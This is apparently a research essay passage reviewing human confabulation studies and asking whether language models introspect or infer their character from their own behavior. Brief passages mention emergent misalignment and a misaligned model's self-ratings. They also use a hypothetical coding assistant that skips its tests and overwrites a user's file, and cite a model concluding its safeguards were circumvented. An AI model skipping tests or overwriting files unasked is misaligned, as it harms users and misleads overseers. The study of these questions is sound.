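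Estimates of how many people miss the swaps depend a good deal on how researchers ask. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, ran a computer version with 32 people in Singapore. The participants mentioned 16.9% of the swaps at the time, which is close to the original figure. Only 12 participants mentioned any, but another 12 reported the swaps later, when a questionnaire asked whether they had noticed any problems with the task. Some of these late reports may be guesses or confabulations, or people may have noticed the swaps and kept quiet.

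In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this by measuring people's pupils, which widen with surprise. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between color photographs on a computer, and the program swapped 8 of their choices. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps. When they looked through all the pairs afterwards, they picked out about 83% of the swaps they had let pass and rarely picked an unswapped pair. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they hadn't mentioned. Many of those who hadn't objected said they thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

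Ten participants never objected, and eight of them said afterwards that they had made up reasons for the picture on the screen. They knew they hadn't chosen it, so they were playing along rather than confabulating. This is a serious problem for any study that treats silence as a failure to notice.

Hidden detection explains less of the original result, though. In a second experiment with black-and-white photographs of women's faces, much like those in the card trick, people later identified only 29% of the swaps they hadn't reported. Their pupils widened at the unreported swaps here too, but a wider pupil doesn't show that a person was aware of the change. Grassi and colleagues call their evidence for hidden detection conclusive. It is strong for the color photographs, but with unfamiliar faces, many people probably did lose track of which one they had chosen.

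A guided interview can also improve detection. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and her co-authors repeated the face experiment and found that people noticed far more swaps when a trained interviewer had helped them describe how they chose. They took this to mean that people can access their decision processes if they are guided to attend to them in the right way. But the interview also gives people more time to recall the face, so it may improve detection only by strengthening that memory.

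People are more likely to notice that their choice has been swapped when they know the options well. Grassi and colleagues cite an experiment in which children chose between familiar brands of chocolate and caught about 85% of the swaps. We would expect this if choice blindness depends on weak internal cues, but familiar brands are also easier to remember and tell apart.

### Measuring the internal evidence

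In these experiments, researchers can only guess how strong a person's internal cue was from the kind of choice she made. Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence when their decisions are supported by weak internal variables*, tried to measure it separately on every trial. They asked 30 people to watch a face and a spiral, both half transparent and overlaid, and to pay attention to whichever they liked. After five seconds, the computer showed them which they had supposedly attended to. On some trials it then asked which they had really attended to and how confident they were.

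The computer used EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The face and the spiral each faded in and out of visual noise about twice a second, one growing clearer as the other faded, and attending to one made its rhythm stronger in the recording. The researchers first trained a decoder for each person on 30 trials in which they told the person what to attend to. In the main experiment, the decoder reconstructed the attended rhythm from the EEG four times a second and correlated it with the rhythm of each image. The image with the higher average correlation over the last second and a half counted as the person's choice.

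Each person completed 480 trials. The feedback matched the decoded choice on 75% of them and showed the other image on the rest, and the researchers warned people that it could be wrong. They counted a report as accurate if it agreed with the decoder. Reports were accurate 71% of the time after true feedback and 57% after false feedback. Sixteen people also did a block without feedback. Compared with that block, true feedback made reports more accurate and false feedback made them less accurate.

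These people confabulated about what they had done, not why. The choice was also especially private, since Nisbett and Wilson list the focus of one's attention among the things that people know better than any observer. Even so, half a second of false feedback often changed what people said about it.

To test whether weak internal evidence was responsible, Rebouillat and colleagues gave each trial a consistency index:

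consistency = strength of the internal evidence ÷ variance of the difference between the two scores.

The strength index is the absolute accumulated difference between the face score and the spiral score. It is high when someone keeps her attention on the face, because the difference is large and steady, and low when her attention wanders, because the difference is small or keeps changing. After false feedback, people were more likely to report their decoded choice correctly when the index was high, and more likely to go along with the feedback when it was low.

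Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing Bem's weak-cue condition with a direct measure of the cue. In a separate analysis, stronger internal evidence made reports more accurate but did not detectably reduce the effect of the feedback. People seem to have combined both sources, which doesn't quite support the idea that they turn to external evidence only when internal evidence fails.

The confidence ratings gave a more surprising result. The table shows how often the reports agreed with the decoder.

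| Feedback | Low confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| True | 58% | 80% |
| False | 66% | 46% |

After false feedback, people were more confident in their confabulations than in their correct reports, although confidence is normally a sign that someone is right. The most confident confabulations also came on trials with a lower consistency index than the hesitant ones. Rebouillat and colleagues conclude that when internal evidence is weak and noisy, the feedback determines how sure people feel as well as what they say.

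These results depend on the decoder, which was about 78% accurate on the training trials. When it made a mistake, the feedback was reversed. If a woman attended to the face but the decoder chose the spiral, the computer would show her a face on a false-feedback trial. She would correctly say that she had attended to the face, and the researchers would count this as a confabulation.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Assume that the decoder was also right 78% of the time in the main experiment, and that its mistakes were unrelated to how people reported. Let t be people's real accuracy when the feedback showed what they had attended to, and f their real accuracy when it showed the other image. Then

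0.78t + 0.22(1 − f) = 0.71
0.78f + 0.22(1 − t) = 0.57

and so t is about 0.82 and f about 0.68. The feedback still makes a difference of 14 percentage points, so that finding is safe. But people would have accepted false feedback 32% of the time and not 43%, and about two in five of the supposed confabulations would be correct reports.

The confidence result is more vulnerable to this problem. People whose choice the decoder misread saw feedback that matched their actual choice, so they had good reason to be confident, but the researchers counted them as confident confabulators. Rebouillat and colleagues checked whether the decoder made more mistakes when the internal evidence was weak and found no sign that it did in the practice trials. They also got the same results after removing trials on which people might have switched at the last moment. These checks support the link between weak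 evidence and inaccurate reports, but they don't remove the misread trials from the comparison of confidence.

Other evidence on confidence points the opposite way. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, altered people's answers in an online survey before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. People let 55% of 4,848 altered answers stand, but were less confident in those than in unaltered answers. The researchers take this as a sign that people detected the change unconsciously. A more mundane explanation is that the altered answers were always near the middle of the scale, and people may have less confidence in moderate opinions. We don't yet know whether people generally feel more or less confident when they confabulate.

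### Accurate reports of what mattered

Nisbett and Wilson's test is whether people can explain their choices better than an observer can. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, applied it with better methods and much larger samples, and people did well. In three studies with about 300 participants each, people made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two movies to watch. Each option had nine attributes, such as a home's size or the amount of traffic nearby. The participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights by fitting mathematical models to each person's choices.

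On average, a person's reported weights correlated with the estimated weights at 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and at 0.57 in the study of movies. About half the people in the studies of homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without such people, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. A sample of decision scientists had predicted lower accuracy. People also reported how they had combined the attributes, for instance whether they had used a shortcut instead of weighing everything. These reports were still related to the estimates, but much more loosely.

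Researchers in older studies may have underestimated how accurately people report the reasons for their choices, because they assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them up. Morris and colleagues estimated that only 40% of people did so. If a man looks only at the rent and says so, researchers who assume he weighed nine attributes will mistake his accurate answer for an error.

These results are consistent with the stockings study. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be accurate when the real cause of a choice is noticeable and seems a plausible reason for it, as the size of a home does. Morris and colleagues didn't ask about influences like the position of a pair of stockings, which is neither noticeable nor a plausible reason for choosing them.

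The comparison with observers is harder for Nisbett and Wilson to explain. Morris and colleagues showed other people all 100 of a participant's choices and paid them for working out the weights accurately. The participants were still more accurate. This also counts against a purely Bemian explanation, because if the participants had only inferred their weights from those choices, the observers should have been able to do as well.

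The participants also had the advantage of already knowing some of their own preferences. Someone who has lived beside a busy road for years knows that she can't stand traffic before she sees the first pair of homes, while an observer has to work it out. She may have learned this by introspection or from how often she has got up at night to close the window. Nisbett and Wilson allowed for such private knowledge but did not count it as access to the process of choosing.

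## The argument from weak introspection to self-inference

The research on people suggests an argument about language models, which runs as follows.

1. Where internal cues are weak, judgments about oneself lean more on other evidence.
2. A language model's internal cues about its own character are weak.
3. A model's behavior is available to it, and it treats that behavior as its own.
4. So a language model tends to infer its character from its behavior.

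The conclusion concerns behavior-based self-inference, in which people or models use their own observed behavior as evidence about their attitudes or character. The argument is a reconstruction. Different authors have defended parts of it, but nobody appears to have combined them.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, come closest. They asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 whether its sampling temperature was high or low. A model has no direct access to this setting, and developers don't train it to detect it, but temperature affects how predictable its writing is. At a low temperature of 0.5, Gemini described how text looks at high and low temperatures, observed that its recent responses had been consistent and unsurprising, and estimated that its temperature was "relatively low." At 1.5, it gave a rambling reply to the same question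 and denied having such a setting.

The low-temperature example contains every step of the argument, but it concerns a software setting instead of a character trait. It is also weak evidence on its own, since a model that always guessed "low" would have been right too.

Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, holds a view close to the argument's conclusion. As Qureshi summarizes it, Evans thinks fine-tuning sometimes changes a model's conception of the character it is playing. His explanation doesn't depend on how well the model can introspect.

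### Support for the premises

Studies of firm and vague attitudes give fairly good support to the claim that people with weak internal cues rely on other evidence. Extending the claim to language models assumes that they combine evidence roughly as people do. They may not, but the claim would hold for any system that gives more weight to more reliable information.

A model's internal cues are also likely to be weak. Geiping (2026) points out in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* that language models don't observe their internal states during training, so they can learn only implicit associations with them. The training text contains no readings of the model's activations, and usually nobody corrects a wrong report about them. Skinner's argument about children applies more strongly to models, because adults can at least see that a child has fallen over before they teach her to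 say "it hurts."

But this weakness comes from how developers usually train models, and they could change that. In many recent models, some layers contain many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Geiping trained models to answer questions such as which expert layer 17 had ranked highest for the word "cat." In a model with 256 experts per layer, a random guess would be right once in 256 tries. The models learned to answer these questions without getting worse at other tasks.

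Carelessness is a harder case than routing. The router's choice is a definite fact about one token, so a researcher can look it up and correct the model's report. A careless disposition shows up over many tasks and may leave no trace in the activations when someone asks about it. A model could therefore report its routing perfectly and still have no useful internal cue about its character.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that current experiments do not establish that models monitor their own states. If they are right, nobody has yet shown that models have strong internal cues, but this does not show that the cues are weak. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, offer more direct evidence that the cues are weak. They found that models' predictions about themselves matched other models' behavior nearly as well as their own.

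A model has access to less of its own behavior than a person does, because its context window holds its replies from the conversation but not its fine-tuning examples. The replies are labeled as the assistant's, but the model also has to treat them as its own. It may mistake a reply that a developer wrote and inserted under the assistant's label for its own. It may also attribute something it did write to a fictional character it was playing.

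Even if all the premises are true, a model may not draw the inference. Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, used Google's Gemma 2 to simulate people in three classic experiments, including the one with the dull peg task. In one version, based on Bem's theory, the simulated people had to work through three questions about themselves before acting. Their attitudes changed much as those of real participants had. A plain version without the questions showed no attitude change in any experiment.

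The success of the first version only weakly supports Bem, because the researchers tuned the simulations by hand to get stable results, and versions based on dissonance also worked. The failure of the plain version is more informative. Gemma 2 could apparently make the inference when a program led it through the steps, but it didn't make it unprompted. But it was playing invented people with their own life histories, so the result may not apply to a newer model describing itself.

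### Three sources for one judgment

A more basic problem is that the premises don't imply the conclusion. When internal cues are weak, the answer has to come from something else, but that could be a general theory rather than behavior. People fall back on such theories to explain their choices, and a model that has learned from a great deal of writing about AI has plenty of material for a theory of what AI assistants are like.

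Suppose a coding assistant has spent an afternoon on a user's website, during which it skipped its tests and overwrote a file. The user then asks how careless it is, on a scale from 0 to 10. Assume that the assistant has an internal cue that points to 2, while its behavior that afternoon points to 8 and its general theory of AI assistants points to 3. We can treat its answer as a weighted average:

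estimate = (internal weight × 2) + (behavior weight × 8) + (theory weight × 3)

weight of a source = (1 ÷ its variance) ÷ (the sum of 1 ÷ variance for all three sources)

The variance of a source measures how widely its readings scatter around the true value, so an unreliable source has a high variance and gets little weight. If the sources are independent and unbiased, no other weighted average gives a more precise estimate. Psychologists use this kind of rule to describe how people combine information from different senses, and Rebouillat and colleagues proposed that people's reports of their own choices work in a similar way.

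If the internal cue has a variance of 1, and the behavior and the theory each have a variance of 4, the values of 1 ÷ variance are 1, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to 1.5. Behavior then gets a weight of 0.25 ÷ 1.5, or 0.17, and the estimate is 3.2. If the internal cue's variance rises to 16, the weight of behavior rises to 0.44 and the estimate to 5.1. The argument depends on a result like this one, in which the same behavior counts for more because the internal cue is weaker.

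If the assistant has a firm theory of what AI assistants are like, with a variance of 0.5, the same weakening of the internal cue raises the weight of behavior only from 0.08 to 0.11.

| Variance of internal cue | Variance of theory | Internal weight | Behavior weight | Theory weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 3.2 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 3.1 |
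| 16 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.86 | 3.5 |

(Because of rounding, the weights in a row don't always add up to exactly 1.)

When the internal cue weakens, the other two sources share the weight it loses in proportion to their reliability. If the theory is firm, eight ninths of that weight goes to the theory and one ninth to behavior. Even with no internal cue, behavior would have a weight of only about 0.11. So even if a model had almost no introspective access, its behavior could still have very little influence on how it describes itself.

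These variances are invented, and real ones would differ between models and between questions. Training may give an assistant a very firm view of what assistants are like. On the other hand, an agent that has worked on one project for hours has far more of its own behavior in its context window than a chatbot answering its first question. The formula describes only a pattern in the answers, which a model could fit without doing any such arithmetic.

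The calculation assumes that the three sources are independent, that none of them is biased, and that the model treats the behavior as its own. Any of these assumptions could be false. If people have written online about how an earlier version of the assistant behaved, and the developer trains the new version on those accounts, the theory and the behavior are no longer independent, and the average counts some of the evidence twice. If a developer trains an assistant to call AI assistants careful whether or not they are, the theory is biased, and an assistant that holds it firmly will consistently give the same wrong answer. If the model treats the afternoon's work as someone else's, that work should have no weight, however reliable the record is.

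### Interpretation, inner sense and transparency

The argument assumes that internal cues can be strong, at least in people. The philosopher Peter Carruthers denies this for attitudes such as beliefs and decisions. He holds that people learn what they themselves think through the same mental faculty they use to work out what others think. He presented this view in *How we know our own minds* (2009) and developed it as the interpretive sensory-access theory in his book *The Opacity of Mind* (2011).

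This faculty receives only sensory information. We interpret a friend from her words, expression and actions, and we interpret ourselves from the same kinds of evidence plus inner speech and mental images. Suppose a woman on a train hears the sentence "I'll call Mum tonight" in her head. On Carruthers's account, she interprets the sentence as a sign of a decision, much as she would if her friend had said it aloud, rather than detecting the decision itself.

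The interpretation is so quick that the person doesn't notice it. *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive...* (2011), a short essay on the theory, suggests that the faculty also has a built-in rule that anyone who thinks they are in a mental state really is in it. The rule saves effort but makes it hard for people to imagine that they could be wrong.

According to Alex Byrne's review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Carruthers makes exceptions for what people see and hear and for their current feelings of wanting or liking, which he thinks they can access without interpretation. The second exception matters for Bem because many of his examples concern what people like. A man enjoying a sandwich could know directly that he is enjoying it, even if he has to work out whether he believes in student control of the university.

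If Carruthers is right, the weak-cue condition looks different. Inner speech and imagery come from inside, so they still count as internal cues, but no cue to an attitude is ever so clear that a person can report the attitude without interpretation. The difference between people with firm and vague attitudes would then be a matter of how much inner evidence they have to interpret alongside their behavior. Weak introspection also wouldn't set language models apart from people. A model that inferred its attitudes from its behavior would be learning about itself in the ordinary way, with less evidence than a person has. (A model that writes out its reasoning before answering does have something like inner speech, though anyone who can see that text can interpret it too.)

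Carruthers considers a compromise in which people have direct access to some of their thoughts and interpret themselves only in other cases. Bem's theory can be read as such a compromise. Carruthers objects that nobody has given a principled explanation of when people have direct access and when they interpret themselves. He says people confabulate even about ordinary thoughts when they should have been paying attention, and direct access ought to work then if it ever does. The weak-cue condition is an attempt at this explanation, but it is not yet a very good one because there is no way to measure a cue's strength in advance.

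His main example comes from dissonance research. Students who freely choose to write in favor of higher tuition fees later say they are less opposed to them. According to Carruthers, a direct question about fees should bring their real opinion to mind. If they had access to it, they would realize they were misreporting it and should feel worse, but they actually feel better.

Carruthers describes the effect in this example as robust and says that it appears only when students feel free to refuse, but the replication in 39 laboratories did not support this. His case now depends more on the other research on confabulation.

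A commenter on Carruthers's 2011 essay raises a different difficulty. A person who treats an inner sentence as a sign of what she believes needs some reason to think that her inner speech usually matches her beliefs. It is hard to see how she could check this without another way of knowing what she believes. Carruthers could answer that she can compare her inner speech with what she then does, just as she compares other people's words with their actions to learn whether to trust what they say.

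People could know their own minds by interpretation and still have privileged access, because nobody else can hear their inner speech. The participants in the study who knew better than observers what had mattered to them in choosing homes and movies may therefore have had either direct access to their preferences or more evidence to interpret. Allen and May, in *Does opacity undermine privileged access?*, doubt that the extra evidence would make people clearly more reliable about their own minds than about other people's.

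The weak-cue condition fits more naturally with inner-sense theories. David Armstrong and William Lycan, among others, have argued that the mind scans its own states, somewhat as the eyes scan a room. Such a scanner could read one attitude clearly and another poorly, and people would have good reason to consult their behavior when the reading was poor. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, many philosophers doubt that people detect their mental states in this way. The evidence for something like an inner sense may be better in Geiping's models than in people, since he could check the models' reports against the router's actual choices.

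Transparency theories explain self-knowledge without scanning or self-interpretation. If someone asks a farmer whether he believes it will rain, he looks at the sky, and once he concludes that it will rain, he can say that he believes it will. Byrne, who defends this view, admits that the step looks strange, because rain is not evidence about anyone's beliefs. But it is reliable, since anyone who reasons from the premise that it will rain already believes it. Carruthers objects that the farmer would first have to detect his own conclusion, which brings back inner sense. Byrne replies that people reason from their beliefs all the time without first detecting them.

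A model with weak internal cues can also use transparency to answer questions about itself without looking at its behavior. If asked whether it approves of insecure code, it can consider how insecure code affects the people who use it. This method is much less useful for questions about character, because nobody can find out whether they are careless by thinking about carelessness.

### What each possibility predicts

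If models infer their character from their behavior, that behavior should influence their self-ratings more when internal cues are weaker. A high self-rating alone can't show that influence, because an internal cue or a general theory could also have produced it. Researchers would have to vary the behavior and measure how much the self-rating changes.

Suppose the coding assistant had done better work that afternoon, so that its behavior pointed to 4 instead of 8. With the looser theory, its estimate would fall by 0.7 points if the internal cue were strong and by 1.8 if it were weak. With the firm theory, the estimate would fall by 0.3 points with a strong cue and 0.4 with a weak one, a difference that a small study could easily miss.

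Discounting implies that an outside cause should reduce the influence of behavior. If the user had ordered the assistant to skip the tests, the afternoon's work would be a less reliable guide to how careless the assistant is. We can represent this by raising the variance of the behavior from 4 to 16. With a weak internal cue and the looser theory, the weight of behavior falls from 0.44 to 0.17, and the estimate falls from 5.1 to 3.7.

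If a model relies on a general theory, it should give about the same answer whether the question is about itself, another model or AI assistants in general. But a model that reasons as Bem described would also give matching answers about itself and another assistant if both had done the same things. To separate these cases, researchers need to vary the record of behavior as well as the subject of the question. The table shows how the answer should compare with the model's original answer about itself.

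| Main basis of the answer | Its own record changes | Its record has an outside cause | Question about another assistant with the same record | Question about another assistant with a different record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal cue | Little change | Little change | Usually different | Usually different |
| Own behavior | Follows the record | Moves away from the record | Same | Different |
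| General theory | Little change | Little change | Same | Same |

The philosophical accounts lead to further predictions. If a model has an inner sense, a change in the relevant activations should change its report even when the text in its context stays the same. If it answers by transparency, new facts about a subject should change the opinion it reports, whatever it has done in the past. If Carruthers's account applies to it, it should make the same kinds of mistakes about itself as about others.

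Fine-tuning makes these possibilities harder to tell apart. *Misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility that a fine-tuned model reports a self-concept it acquired with its misalignment, without inspecting its behavior. This self-concept would stay the same when the record in the context changed, and it would apply to the model but not to other assistants. In the table, it would look just like an internal cue.

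After fine-tuning, even a model's sensitivity to outside causes is ambiguous evidence of self-inference. If the user in every training example asks for insecure code to teach a class, the model may learn to act as a helpful teaching assistant and describe itself as one, without reasoning that the request explains its behavior. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the weights fixed and changing only the information in the context about the model's behavior and the reasons for it.

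## What counts as introspection in a language model

Researchers who study language models mostly agree that an introspective report must be correct and that the state it describes must help cause it. They disagree about which causal paths from the state to the report count. For example, definitions differ on whether a coding assistant introspects when it rereads its work, concludes from its behavior that it is careless, and says so.

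A broad definition of introspection can hide self-perception, which Bem described as inferring one's own internal states from one's own behavior. If reading one's own output counts as introspection, a model that does only this will appear in the literature as able to introspect. The clearest example is a model asked whether its sampling temperature is high or low, which it could infer from the text it has written.

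### How temperature works

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software turns these scores into probabilities before it draws a token. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which z is a token's score and T is the temperature:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

A low temperature exaggerates the differences between scores, and a high one reduces them. Suppose a model has written "Elephants are" and the probabilities for the next word at a temperature of 1 are 0.6 for "large", 0.3 for "gray" and 0.1 for "quivering". At a temperature of 0.5, these become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At 1.5, they become 0.52, 0.33 and 0.16. "Quivering" is about seven times as likely at 1.5 as at 0.5, so someone who finds several such improbable words in a text can reasonably guess that the temperature was high.

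The software applies the temperature only after the model has computed its scores, so the same preceding text produces the same activations at every temperature. The setting can therefore affect a report only by changing which words the software draws, either in the text the model has already written or in the report itself.

### A correct report with the right cause

Comșa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They call this definition lightweight because it doesn't require self-knowledge to be direct or private. The definition fits the view, which Carruthers also holds, that people understand themselves with the same abilities they use to understand others. Their paper opens with E. M. Forster's question "How do I know what I think until I see what I say?",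 which is close to Bem's view of self-knowledge.

In their best example, Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its sampling temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called this simple and factual, and answered "LOW." At 1.5, it wrote about relentless hordes and "quivering scents," called the imagery unconventional, and answered "HIGH." The temperature affected the style, and the model reasoned from the style to its answer. Comșa and Shanahan say the model wasn't always right, and they chose the examples to illustrate the definition, not to measure accuracy.

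The definition excludes some self-reports. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.5 to describe how it had written a poem, it said that it had read the poem aloud several times, which it can't have done. The rest of its account (brainstorming, picturing the savanna, revising) is what a human poet might say. They conclude that the account was probably an imitation of human ones, with no relevant connection to how the model had produced the poem.

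It is harder to say which causal connections are relevant. Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, a model always gives "LOW" a probability of 0.9 and "HIGH" 0.1, whatever sentence it has written. By the formula above, it will answer "HIGH" about 1% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 19% of the time at 1.5. If researchers use both settings equally often, it will be right 59% of the time. The temperature will have caused the difference in how often it answers "HIGH", but the model will have detected nothing. Comșa and Shanahan would presumably reject this case, since their own examples involve reasoning, but their definition doesn't explain why.

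### An advantage over outside observers

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue that the lightweight definition is too broad. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person reads it and correctly says that they have a fever. The fever caused this report, but the person hasn't introspected, because anyone else could have read the thermometer.

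Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access, the standard behind Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) defines a strict version for language models, which requires that the model can work out a quantity because its internal states encode it, and that someone who knows only the model's input and output texts can't reliably do so.

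Song and colleagues allow the outsider more methods. They call a process introspective if it yields information about internal states more reliably than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. The limit on computation is needed because engineers can read every activation of a model they run, so they could in principle learn any fact about its activations. Song and colleagues acknowledge the odd consequence that a model would count as introspecting if it could report the value of a single artificial neuron with little computation, so they suggest that the definition could exclude low-level states.

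They tested the temperature case on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and then judged whether its own temperature was high or low. The researchers ran each of the nine prompts three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, for 567 replies per model. All four models nearly always answered "HIGH" after a request for a crazy sentence and "LOW" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real temperature. Three of them also answered "HIGH" more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants.

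In a second study, Song and colleagues kept only the sentences written at low temperatures (0.5 or below) or high ones (1.5 or above), which left up to 324 per model. They showed each sentence to all four models, with a description of the request that produced it. This gave them three kinds of judgment to compare.

| Who judges the temperature | What the judge has | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The model that wrote the sentence, in the same reply | The request, the sentence and any internal trace of writing it | No better than guessing |
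| The same model in a new conversation | The request and the sentence | No better than guessing |
| Each of the three other models | The request and the sentence | No better than guessing |

Guessing would be right about 50% of the time, because there were two possible answers and equal numbers of low and high settings. The models were no better at judging their own temperature than other models were at judging it.

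The comparison is less informative because none of the models could reliably infer the temperature from the text, although Aoki and colleagues describe the result as showing that another model can. A model that always answers "HIGH" to crazy sentences and "LOW" to factual ones is right exactly half the time on both, so only the sentences with no adjective could have revealed much skill. The models that wrote the sentences may also have been at a disadvantage, because they made their judgments while running at the temperature in question, which can make replies incoherent at the top of the range. The other judges ran at a temperature of 0. The study gives no evidence of privileged access to temperature, but an advantage would have been hard to detect.

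On many newer models, researchers can't simply repeat an experiment that varies temperature. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) lists 205 models, 33 of which offer no control over temperature. These 33 include OpenAI's GPT-5 family and Anthropic's models from Claude Opus 4.7 onward.

### Inference from one's own text

In *Missing the Subject*, the philosopher Daria Zakharova argues that Gemini's correct answers were inferences from past behavior. She compares the model to a person who writes a paragraph about elephants and then has to say, from its style alone, whether they felt anxious or confident while writing it. The person may notice that the paragraph is disordered and correctly say "anxious." They are judging behavior using a theory of how anxious people write, and they could judge a stranger's paragraph equally well.

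She also notes that the philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish, whose liberal account of introspection is close to Comșa and Shanahan's, don't go this far. They don't count it as introspection when a scientist learns about her own mental states by applying a theory to data on her behavior.

Zakharova also argues that a model judging temperature from a text can be wrong about whose temperature it is reporting, because the text could have come from another model. Many philosophers hold that introspection can be wrong about what someone feels but not about who feels it. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker thought that a person who feels their own hunger in the ordinary way cannot sensibly wonder, "Someone is hungry all right, but is it me?" Comșa and Shanahan see a similar problem with models, since any model can take over another's conversation and continue as if the earlier replies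 were its own. This is partly why they asked for the sentence and the judgment in a single reply.

Comșa and Shanahan could accept most of this, because their definition deliberately allows people and models to interpret themselves as they would interpret others. The dispute is therefore partly about the word "introspection". But Bem's description is the relevant one for explaining how models know themselves. The activations carry no direct information about the temperature, so the model has no internal cue to it and relies on what it has written. When Gemini got the answer right by examining its sentence, it was using self-perception, even though the report looked introspective.

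Song and colleagues' results also show how poor such self-perception can be. A model can write a crazy sentence at any temperature if a user asks for one, so a careful observer would discount the sentence as evidence of a high temperature. The four models apparently didn't. Alternatively, they may have paid little attention to their sentences and simply associated the word "crazy" in the request with high temperatures, in which case their answers came from general theory. Researchers could test this by keeping the request the same and swapping the sentence.

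A model could also judge its text using information that a reader of the transcript lacks. When it rereads "quivering," its activations may carry some trace of how unlikely it had rated that word. Another model would have only its own estimate, which might differ. A report that used this trace would still depend on behavior, but not on behavior alone. Song and colleagues found no sign that models use such information.

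### Internal routes and second-order states

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) sets out four criteria for what he calls introspective awareness. A model's description of its internal state must be accurate. It must also be grounded, meaning that it would change if the state were different. The third criterion, internality, requires that the state's influence on the description not pass through the model's sampled output. Finally, the description must come from a metacognitive representation, which is an internal representation of the state itself, such as "a thought about love" rather than just "love".

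The internality criterion rules out the temperature report. Lindsey gives a related example, in which a model notices strange replies earlier in a conversation and concludes that someone has got around its safeguards. He considers this ability useful but not introspective. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts all four criteria and also excludes a model that infers something unusual about its internal state from its strange earlier output.

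Lindsey adds the criterion of metacognitive representation because of a case that passes the other three. Suppose researchers stimulate a model's activations so that it tends to say "love," and then ask what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about," as anyone would, and the stimulation supplies the next word. The answer is true, the state caused it, and the route was internal, but the model may have had no awareness of the state before the word came out. (The model that answers "HIGH" more often merely because the temperature is high is a similar case, since the setting shapes the answer without any recognition.)

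Lindsey admits that he can't demonstrate metacognitive representation directly. Instead, he uses concept injection, in which researchers add a concept's activation pattern to the model's internal state to see whether the model reports it. He asks questions that require more than naming the concept, such as whether the model notices an unexpected thought. If the injected concept is "love," a tendency to say "love" doesn't by itself lead the model to answer "yes."

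Singh and colleagues doubt that this is enough. They require privileged access and second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own representations. Every computation in a language model uses internal states, so using them doesn't by itself make a report introspective. When a model judges that a film review is negative, it relies on activations that represent the review's tone, but its judgment is about the review, not the activations.

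One example is a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of the activations passes a threshold. If interventions usually make activations larger, the rule will detect them reliably. Its output sounds like a description of an inner state, but the rule only checks size. Researchers could show this by testing it on large activations that nobody had altered, which it would wrongly report, and on alterations that left the size unchanged, which it would miss.

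Singh and colleagues would also want to see a model use the supposed self-monitoring, for example by hedging its answers when its processing is abnormal. They would still regard that evidence as open to challenge, and they offer no direct test of second-order computation. Such a test would be hard to devise because philosophers don't agree on what makes one state a representation of another. Singh and colleagues' definition is the strictest of the four and the hardest to apply.

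### A trained answer and a simulated one

Many models correctly say that they are transformers. Lindsey uses this as an example of an accurate but ungrounded report, because a model can learn to say so in training without examining itself. A different kind of network trained on the same answers would presumably also call itself a transformer. Comșa and Shanahan would exclude the report as well, because it lacks the required causal link to the model's internal state. The report also fails the other two definitions, since anyone can look up the answer.

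A model trained to give correct answers about its internal signals may still not base its answers on those signals. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes models that learned to report such signals through ordinary supervised fine-tuning but developed "causal bypass", meaning that their reports didn't depend on the signals in the intended way. Intervening on the signal during training reduced the problem. Similarly, a model trained to call itself harmless may not base that answer on whether it is harmless.

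The definitions disagree more about a model that simulates its own answer. Suppose someone asks a model whether, if it had to name a river, the name would begin with a vowel. The model might silently come up with "Amazon" and answer yes. The report is accurate and an internal state caused it, so it meets Comșa and Shanahan's definition. Singh and colleagues accept that simulation can involve privileged access, because someone who sees only the question can't tell which river the model would name. But they deny that it is second-order, because the model can check the first letter of "Amazon" without representing the fact that it would say "Amazon."

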